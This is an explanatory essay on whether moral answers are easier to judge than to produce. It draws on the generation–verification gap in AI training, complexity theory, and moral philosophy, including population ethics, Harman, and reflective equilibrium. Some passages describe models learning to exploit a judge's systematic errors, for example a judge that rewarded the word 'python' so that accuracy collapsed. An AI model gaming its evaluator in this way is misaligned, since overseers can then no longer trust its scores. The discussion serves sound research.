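# Whether judging moral answers is easier than producing them

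## What does it mean to say that judging an answer is easier than producing one?

People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced themselves. A student stuck on a problem, for example, can usually follow the solution at the back of the book. AI researchers use the term "generation–verification gap" for the difference between how well someone judges answers and how well they produce them. Much AI training relies on this gap. In one common method, a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The judge may be a person, another model, or the same model. Where judging is easier, a model can learn to do things that nobody knew how to demonstrate.

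It is less clear that this works in ethics. Suppose Ana has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, and her mother, who lives alone and has had a bad week, asks her to come over that day. Ana asks for advice and is told that she should keep the promise, because her friend can't find anyone else by Saturday, and that she could drive to her mother's on Sunday. "Keep the promise" is a moral verdict, the bare conclusion about what is right, wrong or permissible. A moral answer is the verdict plus the reasons, considerations and options given with it. If Ana gets two such answers, can she pick the better one more reliably than she could have written it?

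The idea that she can borrows a good deal of its plausibility from mathematics, where the questions are tidier.

### Puzzles that are hard to solve and easy to check

Finding out whether some of the numbers 14, 23, 37, 41, 58, 66, 79 and 92 add up to exactly 201 could mean trying 255 selections, and even with shortcuts the search takes a while. Checking a proposed selection, such as 23 + 41 + 58 + 79 = 201, takes seconds. Each number added to the list doubles the number of selections, so a list of sixty has more than a billion billion, but checking one still means adding up at most sixty numbers. Sudoku and crosswords are also easier to check than to solve.

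Computer scientists study this contrast under the name P versus NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of searching Facebook for 300 users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a significantly faster method than trying every group of 300, yet checking one group only requires looking up 44,850 pairs. Tens of thousands of such problems are versions of one another, so a fast method for any of them could be used to solve all the others quickly.

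Every problem in P is also in NP, because a judge who can solve a problem quickly can ignore the proposed solution and work it out afresh. Nobody has publicly proved whether the two classes are the same, as of early December 2026. Most computer scientists believe they differ, according to Basu and Sabin (2026) in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. If they do, some problems are far harder to solve than to check. In November, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of the corresponding statement in algebra, which Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. A proof either way about P and NP would not settle how hard these problems are in practice. Fortnow notes that the classes could be equal because of an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, or different even though existing software handles the cases people care about well.

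These examples are limited evidence about judging in general, because NP includes only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Even in the number puzzle, some claims are hard to check. If somebody claims that *no* selection from a list of sixty numbers hits the target, they can't prove it by pointing to a few numbers, and nobody knows a short proof that would work in general. Many moral claims have this form, such as "this wrongs nobody" and "there is no kinder way to tell him." To check them, we would have to rule out every person or option the speaker might have overlooked.

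### Three claims that are easy to confuse

In December 2022, Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, gave "Evaluation is easier than generation" as a reason for optimism about AI safety in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, and called it a very general principle. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, makes a more cautious claim in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, that *some* tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. Both statements compare how hard it is to judge an answer with how hard it is to produce one, but people who rely on them often need to show that judging is easy, or that it is reliable enough to learn from.

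Checking a tax return takes less work than preparing one, but it isn't easy, and most people could do neither well. Whether the checking is reliable enough depends on its purpose. An auditor who catches half of all false claims may deter fraud effectively. But the same auditor would be a bad teacher for an apprentice who learns only from which returns get through, because the apprentice would learn to make the kinds of false claims the auditor misses.

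A producer can learn from a judge even when judging is no easier than producing. Two equally good proofreaders, for example, can improve each other's work as long as they miss different mistakes. But judging won't catch a mistake that the producer and the judge both make.

### The program that halts

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that judging an answer is not always easier than producing one. His example is computer programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop instead of running forever. It is trivial to write one, such as a program that prints a word and ends, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it halts. He concludes that verification is easier than generation *among problems for which verification is easy*, which he considers a much less impressive claim.

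The best reply in the comments uses the example of a pile of sand. Someone asked for a pile more than six inches tall can make one of twelve inches. If they bring one of 6.000001 inches, the judge would need very precise instruments, and perhaps a philosophical view about what "tall" means, to decide whether it qualifies. But she can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt. A judge who may reject borderline answers and ask for clearer ones only needs to recognise the clear ones.

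This is a strong reply, and the discussion after it centered on whether the producer is trying to fool the judge. A producer who is will search for answers that look clear but aren't. One commenter argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing it only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Someone replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that threat either, and that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. The point about flaws seems right, and it is a good reason to help judges find them. But as another commenter objected, the judge still has no way to confirm that no flaws remain.

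Two smaller points from the same discussion matter more for ethics. The first is that an answer can be easier to check if the producer supplies more than the answer itself. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but verifying from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors is very hard. If the producer also supplies the factors, the check becomes easy. A bare moral verdict is a little like the product, and the reasons in a full moral answer give some of the help that the factors give. But multiplying the factors settles the matter, whereas persuasive reasons can still support the wrong verdict, and ethics has few tests that would expose this.

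"Generate" also changes its meaning between the examples. In the number puzzle, it means solving a problem that somebody else has set. In the halting example, it means finding any object with a certain property. Most moral questions are already set, as in the puzzle. Ana can ask for clearer advice if what she gets is muddled, but she can't exchange the situation she faces on Saturday for an easier one. If hers is a hard case, one on which informed and careful people still disagree, there may be no clear-cut answer to ask for, as there was with the twelve-inch pile.

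### Which kind of gap would a moral one be?

Judging an answer can be easier than producing one for different reasons. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish at least three kinds of gap between judging and producing in language models.

In a computational gap, finding a solution takes a long search but checking one doesn't, as in the number puzzle. There is a right answer to compare with, although the skill is difficult to trace to particular pieces of a model's training data.

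A factual gap is the difference between recognition and recall. Someone who can't remember the capital of a country may still pick it from a list. Similarly, a language model chooses between two words to answer "Is Paris the capital of France?" but must find the right word in its entire vocabulary to answer "What is the capital of France?" Davidson and colleagues chose factual gaps for their training experiments because researchers can measure both abilities objectively and trace them to specific training data.

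In an aesthetic gap, judging is easier than producing, but nobody has an objective measure of success. People recognise that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant without being able to explain why, let alone write like that. Language models can likewise rate a stronger model's output above their own without being able to match it.

Moral judgment involves all three to some degree. Ana may have to search hard for an arrangement that suits her friend, her mother and her work schedule, but see at once that a proposed one does. She may not recall that her friend drove her to hospital last year, but recognise immediately that it matters when someone mentions it. And one reply may simply strike her as wiser than another, though she can't say why.

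It matters which of these dominates. If moral difficulty is mostly search, a judge can check the proposed arrangement constraint by constraint. If it is mostly recall, the judge has an advantage only on considerations someone has raised, and she won't notice those everyone left out. If it is mostly like taste, her feeling of having recognised the better answer is nearly all the evidence there is, so it is hard to tell whether a confident judge is a good one. The three definitions don't settle which dominates, and the mixture may well vary from one moral question to the next.

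### What a judge is worth, in numbers

Whatever the source of a judge's skill, a little arithmetic shows how much it improves the answers that get through. Let *g* be the share of answers that are right before anyone judges them. Let *t* be the rate at which the judge accepts right answers and *f* the rate at which the judge accepts wrong ones. Then the share of accepted answers that are right is

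*gt* / (*gt* + (1 − *g*)*f*).

If 40 of 100 answers are right (*g* = 0.4), a judge with *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.3 accepts 32 of the right answers and 18 of the 60 wrong ones, so 64% of the accepted answers are right. If wrong answers become more convincing and *f* rises to 0.8, the judge accepts the same 32 right answers along with 48 wrong ones. Only 40% of the accepted answers are then right, the same share as before judging. Selection raises this share only when *t* is greater than *f*, and lowers it when *f* is greater.

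The formula also shows how much the sand-pile reply helps. A fussy judge who accepts only very clear answers might have *t* = 0.4 and *f* = 0.05. She rejects more than half of the right answers, but 16 of the 19 answers she accepts are right, about 84%. A judge's approval quickly becomes less reliable on harder questions. With *g* = 0.1, only 8 of the 35 answers accepted by the original judge (*t* = 0.8, *f* = 0.3) are right, about 23%, even though her error rates are the same as before.

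Comparing the judge's accuracy with the producer's can hide all this. A judge with *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.8 is useless, but still classifies 44 of the hundred answers correctly, against the 40 that the producer got right, which looks like a small generation–verification gap. Someone who rejected every answer without reading it would score 60. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of a judge who always gives the likelier label. The judge with *f* = 0.3 classifies 74 correctly, which is 34 points above the producer but only 14 above that baseline.

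In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call the improvement from selection "verifier gain". It is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of answers that were right before selection, or 24 points in the first example. They tested 37 language models on nine sets of questions with known answers, including Sudoku. For 144 pairings of a producer with a judge, they also had the producer try again, up to ten times, until the judge accepted an answer, and the predicted gains tracked the actual ones. The gains were larger on mathematical and logical tasks. They were smallest when a model judged its own answers, since models tend to favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. In this arithmetic, such shared errors mean a high *f* for the mistakes that the producer makes.

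Making more attempts doesn't compensate for a weak judge. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) splits the chance of success into two factors, the chance that the judge accepts any answer and the share of accepted answers that are right. In the 64% example, the judge will almost certainly accept one of ten attempts, but the accepted answer is still wrong 36% of the time. Taking a majority vote among several judges can even lower that 64%, if it raises the rate of wrong acceptances by a larger factor than the rate of right ones. This can happen when most of the wrong answers fool most of the judges.

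Training on a judge's scores demands more of the judge than picking an answer once, because the producer adapts. In the simplified mathematical model of *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the producer improves if *t* − *f* is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets steadily worse if it is negative. That model assumes the judge's errors are random. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic judges and found that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning down. In one experiment, researchers reversed the judge's scores on 40% of the questions, and the model still rose from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when the scores were correct. Errors that the producer can learn to trigger are far more damaging. When a judge wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python", the share of right answers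 fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

So a single percentage can't measure whether a judge is reliable enough to learn from. A judge of moral answers that slightly but consistently favors a warm tone might do well on a fixed set of answers but badly as a teacher.

### Right by what standard?

The letters *g*, *t* and *f* make sense only if some answers are right. The meaning of "right" is clear for a number puzzle, but for a moral answer there are at least four standards of correctness, or things one might compare a judgment with before calling it right. An example is the advice that Ana should keep her promise and see her mother on Sunday.

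- **A moral fact.** The advice is right if Ana really ought to keep the promise, whatever she or anyone else thinks about it.
- **Good reasoning.** The advice is right if it gets its facts straight (the friend really has nobody else), leaves out nothing important and reaches a verdict that its reasons support. Advice to go to her mother could meet this standard too.
- **The judge's own considered view.** If Ana is the judge, the advice is right if she would endorse it once she knew the relevant facts and had thought it over calmly.
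- **A consensus.** The advice is right if most people would agree with it, or most members of some chosen group, such as ethicists.

The same judge can do well by one standard and badly by another. Suppose everyone in Ana's town mistakenly thinks that a daughter must always put her mother first. A judge who has absorbed this opinion will score very well against the town's consensus but poorly against the moral truth. A gap between judging and producing also appears more easily under some standards than others. Ana has an advantage when her first reactions are measured against her own considered view, because both are hers, but this advantage isn't evidence that she tracks anything beyond her own views.

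The dispute over moral facts changes the answer here. If there are none, no answer is right by the standard of matching them, and it makes no sense to ask whether judges or producers come closer to it. The other three standards still apply, and researchers can study them without settling the dispute. If there are moral facts, the other three are at best indirect evidence, and researchers have to show that reasoning well, reflecting or agreeing with the majority makes a judge more likely to be right.

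### The optimistic argument

The most natural reason for optimism is that, in everyday life, people seem to find it much easier to tell whether an outcome fits their values than to bring it about. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that far more people criticise outcomes than achieve them. Young children know what they want, and can tell when things have gone wrong even in new situations, long before they can do much about it. Millidge adds that language models seem to have picked up a fairly robust understanding of human values from text, because people discuss their values all the time. A judge who is unsure about an outcome can also play safe by assuming it is bad.

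Millidge doesn't think the argument settles whose values an AI system should have, and he warns that a system which optimises directly against a judge may find outcomes that the judge wrongly likes. His claim that very few human problems come from mistaking bad situations for good ones also looks too strong. People can wonder for years whether it was right to change jobs or move to another country, even when they know how things turned out.

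The bigger difficulty is that the argument compares bringing about an outcome with judging it. Bringing about an outcome takes money, time, skill and other people's cooperation, so it is harder than forming an opinion about it. But producing a moral answer only requires working out what to do, and the judge has to work out much the same thing, often before there is any outcome to look at. Playing safe is also less help here, because turning down every doubtful option is itself a choice with consequences. Ana can easily recognise a good Saturday, when her friend is in the new flat and her mother has had company. She can't have both, and recognising that each is good doesn't help her decide which one to give up.

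## Which parts of a moral answer can be checked?

Suppose Ana wants to know only whether it would be wrong to break her promise on Saturday, and her brother says it would. To judge whether he is right, Ana has to decide whether breaking the promise would be wrong. Her own verdict is "wrong" if she accepts his and "permissible", the only other option, if she rejects it. Either way she has produced a verdict, and it is right exactly when her judgment of his verdict is right.

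When only two verdicts are possible, nobody can be better at judging them than at producing them. If Ana rejects "wrong", she has the other verdict at once, whereas someone who rejects one selection in the number puzzle still has 254 others to search. If she were better at judging, she could produce a verdict by imagining that somebody had offered her "wrong" and judging that.

The argument doesn't cover every moral question. Someone who asks how much of her income to give away faces many possible answers, and ruling out 1% barely helps her find the right one. The argument also leaves out what Ana might infer from who said "wrong". If her brother has good moral judgment, his verdict is evidence. But then she is relying on his judgment instead of checking it, and she needs some way to tell who judges well, which is itself difficult.

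When a question has only two possible verdicts, any gap in difficulty between judging an answer and producing one must come from the reasons, considerations and options that accompany the verdict. Separating these from the verdict may seem artificial, since a reason can change how the judge sees the whole question. Ana might think it permissible to cancel on her friend until her brother points out that the friend has to hand back the keys to the old flat on Saturday night. She then thinks it would be wrong, and her new verdict may well be better than the one she reached alone.

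That is a good description of how advice helps, but it doesn't make the verdict itself easier to judge than to produce. Once Ana has heard about the keys, she can produce the verdict as well as she can judge it. Reasons can also change her view for the worse. If her brother had wanted her to cancel, he could have reminded her how lonely their mother sounded on the phone, and that might have swayed her just as much. Reasons make Ana a better judge only if they move her towards right verdicts more often than wrong ones, so it matters how well she can check them.

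### A dying woman's secret

Ruth is dying of bowel cancer. She tells her nephew Daniel that she had a son at nineteen and gave him up for adoption. Her two daughters don't know, and she asks Daniel never to tell them. He promises. After the funeral, one of the daughters asks him whether her mother was hiding something. Daniel asks for advice. The advice is to keep the secret, because he gave his word, the secret was Ruth's to tell, and telling it would hurt the daughters and help nobody. If they ask again, he can say that Ruth confided in him and that he promised to keep it to himself.

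"Help nobody" is a factual premise, and it may be false. If Ruth's bowel cancer was a kind that runs in families, her son may be at risk, and regular screening could save his life. A laboratory can test stored tissue for the known inherited mutations. That is about as decisive as a check on any part of a moral answer can be, because the result doesn't depend on anyone's moral judgment. It is harder to check whether the news would hurt the daughters, though Daniel could learn something useful from people who found out late in life that they had a half-brother.

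Daniel can also check whether the verdict follows from the reasons. The argument might be that he should keep a promise unless breaking it would prevent serious harm, that breaking this one would not, and that he should therefore keep it. Anyone who has studied logic can confirm that the conclusion follows, and so can a computer once somebody has translated the argument into a formal language. But an adviser can make any argument valid by adding the premise that the verdict is true if the other premises are, and Daniel would then have to judge whether that premise is true.

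Daniel could test the adviser's consistency by describing the same case with an uncle instead of an aunt, or a daughter given up for adoption instead of a son. An adviser who now recommends telling has to point to a difference that matters or withdraw one of the two verdicts. The comparison doesn't show which verdict is wrong, and an adviser who makes the same mistake every time will pass.

The answer also leaves out the son, though it mentions Ruth, Daniel and the daughters. The son may be at risk and may have spent years looking for his mother. Daniel could easily have overlooked him too, but he can confirm the omission as soon as somebody points it out. As with flaws in a paper, he can't confirm that it is the only one. New options are also easier to judge than to think of. Someone might suggest that the hospital pass a warning to the son through the adoption agency without the daughters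 knowing. Daniel may never have thought of this, but he can ring the agency to find out whether it is possible.

Suppose the test comes back negative, so that nobody has a medical reason to know. Two advisers agree on all the facts and on the list of considerations: the promise, Ruth's wish, the shock to her daughters, and the interest that they and their brother have in knowing about one another. One adviser thinks a promise to a dying woman outweighs the rest, while the other gives priority to the living. They disagree only about how much weight each consideration should get, and it is hard to think of anything that would show which adviser is right.

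Daniel could tell the daughters and learn how they take the news, but even if they are overjoyed, the first adviser can still maintain that he wronged Ruth. He could think about similar cases, such as a promise to burn a dead friend's letters unread, but his verdicts about those depend on the same sense of how much promises to the dead matter. If he asks other people, he finds out how they weigh things. Consistency does rule out some weights. Someone who would break a deathbed promise to avoid a mildly awkward dinner can't easily claim that such promises outweigh two women's interest in knowing their brother. But very different sets of weights are consistent, and tests of fact and logic don't rule out any of them.

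This makes hard cases especially difficult to judge. Careful people who disagree about a fact can often check it, so the disagreements that remain among them tend to be about how much weight to give each consideration.

### What a proof can settle

Moral philosophy does contain some results that anyone can check without weighing anything. Several come from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit described what he called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. Most people find this very hard to believe. But Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, points out that nobody can reject it while accepting two other principles that look harmless:

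- **Mere addition.** Adding people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anyone else, doesn't make an outcome worse.
- **Equality.** If two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal while the other is unequal and has lower average welfare, the equal one is better.

The proof starts with 100 people who each have a welfare of 100, which represents an excellent life. A welfare of 1 or 2 represents a life barely worth living. The first step adds 9,900 people at 1 without affecting the original hundred. By mere addition, the result is no worse. It contains 10,000 people with a total welfare of 19,900, or 1.99 each on average. The second step compares this population with 10,000 people who are all at 2. That population is the same size, perfectly equal and slightly better off on average, so it is better by the equality principle. So 10,000 people with lives barely worth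 living are better than 100 people with excellent ones. The same steps work for any starting population, if we add enough people.

The proof also assumes that any two populations are comparable and that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Given those assumptions, anyone who accepts both principles and still rejects the Repugnant Conclusion has made a mistake. A reader can confirm this in a minute or two without any view about how good the populations are, although philosophers and economists took years to work out results of this kind. The number puzzle has the same sort of gap between finding an answer and checking it.

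The proof doesn't settle which claim to give up. Many philosophers gave up mere addition, but Arrhenius then proved a more complicated theorem that doesn't use it. Anyone who avoids the Repugnant Conclusion and keeps a few other modest conditions must now accept one of two unwelcome results. Either an unequal population can be better than an equal one with higher average welfare, or it can be better to add people whose lives are worse than nothing than to add people whose lives are worth living. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) also addresses people who accept the Repugnant Conclusion. It replaces the requirement to avoid that conclusion with a condition that is harder to reject, which is that a vast number of lives barely worth living can't make up for the loss of the excellent lives together with any amount of terrible suffering. This proof doesn't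 assume that every pair of populations can be compared, and *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* shows that similar theorems hold even if "better than" isn't transitive.

Each theorem rules out a way of avoiding unwelcome conclusions, but other ways remain. Arrhenius's 2011 proof assumes that only finitely many levels of welfare lie between any two, so that small steps lead from an excellent life down to a barely good one. Someone who thinks that no series of small losses could do this can reject the assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* lists eight ways to respond, including accepting that no satisfactory population ethics exists. Arrhenius thought the prospects for dropping any of his conditions were gloomy. But in Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?*, 29 philosophers and economists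 agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Everyone in this dispute can accept the proofs. They disagree about how much an unwelcome implication should count against a theory, which is another disagreement about weights.

Computers can help with the part that proofs do settle. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) describes attempts to translate published proofs of Arrow's theorem into a form that a computer can check. The theorem shows that no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. The computer scientist Tobias Nipkow found two omissions in the central lemma of one published proof. According to *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023), in 2013 a program called Leo-II found a previously unnoticed contradiction among the axioms of Kurt Gödel's argument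 for the existence of God. The same work encodes the Repugnant Conclusion for a proof assistant. It separates two senses of "better than", one for statements and one for possible worlds, and suggests that this is a less drastic response than abandoning transitivity.

AI systems already produce computer-checked proofs in mathematics, so they could contribute to moral philosophy in the same way. A model could try thousands of combinations of plausible principles, look for contradictions or surprising consequences, and use a proof checker to reject invalid arguments. Nobody would have to trust the model's moral judgment, but people would still have to decide whether the formal statements capture the principles they care about, whether the assumptions are plausible and whether the result is worth knowing. A valid proof can be worthless because one of its definitions already contains the conclusion.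 Even a good impossibility proof shows only that the assumptions can't all hold, and people still have to choose which one to drop.

### One case against a principle

Counterexamples are a more familiar check. Harman, in *Ethics and observation*, considers the principle that we should always choose five people alive and one dead over one alive and five dead. The principle seems right when a doctor in an emergency room can save either one badly injured patient or five others. But Harman then imagines five patients who each need a different organ, and a healthy man in the hospital for routine tests. A surgeon could save the five by cutting the man up and giving them his organs. Nearly everyone thinks this would be wrong, and if it is, the principle is false.

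A hundred cases like the emergency room wouldn't establish the principle, because it covers every case and the next one might be an exception. The transplant case alone is enough to refute it. That case is hard to think of but easy to appreciate, so judging a refutation of a principle is easier than producing one.

A counterexample is less conclusive against a moral principle than against a claim in arithmetic. If someone claims that no selection from a list of numbers adds up to 201, finding one that does settles the matter. Someone defending a moral principle can still accept that the surgeon should operate, amend the principle so that it no longer covers the case, or try to explain away the reaction that operating would be wrong. Peter Singer tries the last of these with a related pair of cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* discusses. Many people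 think it acceptable to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push a large person off a footbridge to stop it. Singer suggests that we react more strongly to the push because our ancestors could kill one another at close range, whereas nobody could kill by diverting a trolley until the last century or two. He thinks that difference has no moral significance.

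Singer's explanation may be right, but he has to show that nothing else accounts for the two reactions. Opponents will say that pushing a man uses him as a tool in a way that diverting a trolley doesn't. Like an impossibility theorem, a counterexample shows that two claims, in this case a principle and a verdict about a case, can't both be true. The transplant case is a strong counterexample because most people are far more confident of the verdict than of the principle. A verdict about Daniel's case would refute very little, since anyone whose principle it contradicted could reject the verdict.

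### Recognising what you didn't know

If neither proofs nor counterexamples settle the weights, perhaps people can recognise the right ones when they see them. In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates how anyone can look for something without knowing what it is. The puzzle is that someone who already knows the answer has no reason to look for it, while someone who doesn't know it won't recognise it when they find it.

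Someone who doesn't know an answer may still be able to recognise it, because she may know a test it has to pass. Anyone who can add, for example, can check whether a set of numbers sums to 201. Socrates illustrates this with a boy who has never studied geometry and has to find a square with twice the area of a given one. The boy first doubles the sides, and sees from the drawing that this makes the area four times as large. When Socrates draws a square on the diagonal of the original, the boy can count the triangles inside it and see that it is the right size.

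Daniel has tests for some parts of his question. He knows how to find out whether the cancer was hereditary, and he knows roughly what it would mean to have overlooked someone. But he has no test like the triangles for how much weight to give each consideration. He only has a feeling that one answer is right, and Meno can fairly ask how he knows it is the answer he was looking for.

Socrates' explanation was that the soul learned everything before birth, so learning is remembering. The encyclopedia describes a more modest idea, "maieutic reflection" (from the Greek word for midwifery), in which careful questions turn a person's half-formed hunches into explicit beliefs. If moral inquiry works like this, Daniel can recognise an answer he couldn't have stated because in some sense he already held it. But that would only make it his view, and the view could still be false.

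### Why a moral reaction may be poor evidence

Harman's argument about observation makes this worry more precise. He allows that people make moral observations. Someone who turns a corner and sees children set fire to a cat immediately sees that it is wrong, much as a physicist who sees a vapor trail in a cloud chamber thinks "There goes a proton." The two thoughts differ in what explains them.

According to Harman, an observation supports a theory only if what the theory describes helps explain why somebody made the observation. The best explanation of the physicist's thought includes a real proton, which caused the trail, while the best explanation of the passer-by's includes the children, the gasoline, the cat and her own moral outlook. Her thought can apparently be explained without assuming that the act really is wrong, since her upbringing would have produced the same reaction either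 way. Her reaction is therefore evidence about her, but it doesn't seem to be evidence about any moral fact. Harman adds that mathematics is in a better position than ethics. Nobody can see the number 12, but scientists need mathematics to explain what they do see, so their observations support it indirectly.

Applied to judges, the argument implies that their approval of a moral answer is evidence of their moral outlook and little else. The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon rejects the claim that the passer-by would have reacted the same way even if the act hadn't been wrong. As Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) explains his reply, the act is wrong because it is gratuitously cruel. If it hadn't been wrong, the children would have been doing something else, such as stroking the cat, and she wouldn't have thought that was wrong. So her judgment does depend on whether the act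 is wrong.

This seems a fair answer for the cat. It works because everybody already agrees that gratuitous cruelty is wrong, so we can say how the scene would have to change. It doesn't help much with Daniel's case. An adviser who thinks it's wrong to tell the daughters can say that he wouldn't think so if it weren't. The adviser who disagrees can say the same about her own verdict, but both are assuming the weights in dispute.

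Harman concedes that his requirement is too strict as it stands. Facts about the average American don't explain what we observe about any particular American, yet we have plenty of evidence about the average American. Wrongness may likewise consist of observable things, such as suffering and broken trust. But to use this idea, a judge would have to know which observable things matter and how much each counts.

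### Can anyone calibrate a moral judge?

People trust many instruments without understanding them fully, because somebody has tested them against things of known size or weight. In Cummins (1998), *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, the philosopher Robert Cummins argues that intuitions, the immediate judgments philosophers have about cases, can't pass such a test. Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, reconstructs his reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

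1. We should trust a source of evidence only if we can calibrate it, as Galileo could calibrate his telescope by pointing it at objects of known size, shape and distance.
2. To calibrate intuitions, we would need to know the right answers in some way that doesn't rely on intuitions, including those of experts.
3. Only a fully worked-out theory of the subject could tell us those answers.
4. If we had such a theory, we would no longer need intuitions.
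5. So we can calibrate intuitions only when we don't need them, and until then we shouldn't trust them.

Irikefe objects that by Cummins's standard nobody could trust their eyes. An eye test relies on the eyesight of the person who gives it, and anyone who tested that person's eyes relied on their own. Hearing and touch don't solve the problem, because they need calibration too. Yet people do test eyesight successfully. So it must be acceptable to check some perceptions against others, and Cummins's standard is too strict.

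*Intuition & Calibration* (Weinberg, Crowley, Gonnerman and colleagues, 2012) proposes a less demanding standard. It argues that to calibrate an instrument, we need known answers for only part of its range, provided we understand how it works well enough to tell whether its accuracy extends to the rest. A moral judge who did well on easy cases could then earn some trust on harder ones. Weinberg and colleagues think there is no good way to do this yet, though there may be one later. Irikefe is more hopeful. He argues that we judge philosophers' cases with the same abilities we use every day to tell kindness from cruelty, so we can trust those abilities wherever a case describes something that could easily happen in the world as it is. Surveys can then show whether people's judgments about a particular case are stable. In one study he cites, researchers asked people in 23 countries whether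 someone whose belief is true only by luck really knows it, and in every country roughly 70% to 90% gave the answer most philosophers give.

Yet Daniel's case passes the test of realism, since families have secrets like Ruth's, and it is still hard. Easy moral cases are often easy because all the considerations point the same way or one of them dominates. Success on such cases shows that a judge can notice what matters, but it is little evidence that she can weigh considerations correctly when they conflict, as she must here. Steady agreement, as in the survey about knowledge, rules out some kinds of error but doesn't show that the majority is right.

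Another reply to Cummins is that moral thinking starts from judgments that are all open to revision, not from trusted readings. This is how reflective equilibrium works, the method John Rawls made famous. Cath (2016), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, describes three stages. First, you gather your initial judgments, leaving out, on Rawls's version, those you made while upset or with something to gain. Next, you look for principles that would account for them. Then you adjust the judgments and principles to fit each other until they agree. In the wide version, which most of its supporters prefer, the result also has to fit everything else you have reason to believe, including psychologists' findings about bias. Daniel might begin by thinking that he must keep every promise to the dying, realise that he wouldn't keep a promise to hide a crime, and settle on a principle with limits.

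This process can expose many mistakes, and a judge can check whether somebody has followed it carefully. It is less likely to expose an error shared by a moral judgment and the theory used to defend it. Suppose Daniel defends his principle with the theory that dead people still have interests, but believes the theory only because breaking promises to them feels wrong. The theory agrees with the feeling but gives his principle no additional support. Norman Daniels, who developed the method after Rawls, therefore required background theories to rest on different judgments from the ones they support.

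Even with that requirement, someone who starts with bad enough moral beliefs may keep them. Cath discusses an objection by Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, who imagine a man who calmly and confidently judges that people are morally required to kill at random from time to time. He could apply reflective equilibrium flawlessly and still believe this. Cath replies that if the man's other beliefs resemble ours, the method will soon remove this one, because it conflicts with so many of them. If most of his beliefs are equally strange, it is less obvious that he is being unreasonable by his own standards. But a judge who approves of random killing isn't one to learn from, even if he is reasonable in that sense. Defenders of reflective equilibrium often concede that it may not lead to the truth, and claim only that it produces justified beliefs.

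### Feedback that never comes

Ethics is one of several subjects in which answers are hard to check when people need them. Nobody can grade a forecast about the next decade today, or confirm that a new AI system is safe to release before anyone has released it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, compares ethics with such fields in an essay about building AI systems that do "human-like philosophy". People can eventually check a forecast, and in the meantime they can grade older or shorter-term ones to learn which methods and forecasters to trust. With safety arguments, they can look at how similar ones held up when less was at stake. Carlsmith argues that in ethics this kind of feedback never arrives. We can see how moral opinion changes and where it settles, but it could settle on the wrong view.

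Much of what looks like moral feedback in everyday life concerns factual premises. This includes many cases where people regret a choice or a policy that sounded fair turns out to be cruel. If Daniel tells the daughters and they are devastated, he learns that he misjudged how they would take it. If he comes to regret breaking his word, he has changed his mind about how much each consideration matters, and his later opinion may or may not be the better one.

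Carlsmith thinks that getting good philosophy out of capable AI systems is mostly part of the wider problem of getting good work out of them wherever experiments and formal proofs can't easily settle its quality, and that much the same methods apply. He allows that ethics may need especially careful effort, partly because feedback is missing and partly because there may be no objectively correct way to do ethics.

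### If moral truth depends on us

Whether moral truths exist, and what they depend on, matters a lot for the weights but not for the argument about two verdicts or the tests of fact and logic.

Suppose first that moral truth is independent of what anyone thinks. Then Daniel could reflect perfectly and still be wrong about how much a promise to the dead matters. Ronzoni and Valentini argue that people using reflective equilibrium can treat moral intuitions as uncertain reflections of an independent moral reality, and removing bias and contradiction might well bring someone closer to it. But nobody could measure how much closer. To find out how often a judge accepts right and wrong answers in hard cases, we would need to know which answers are right without relying on judgments like hers. So even if people were much better at recognising correct weights than at coming up with them, we would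 have no way to find out.

If instead there are no moral truths of any kind, nobody can be right or wrong about the weights. Harman calls this view nihilism, and notes that moderate nihilists keep moral judgments but treat them as expressions of feeling or as commands. A nihilist can still care whether Ruth's cancer was hereditary and be glad that somebody remembered the son.

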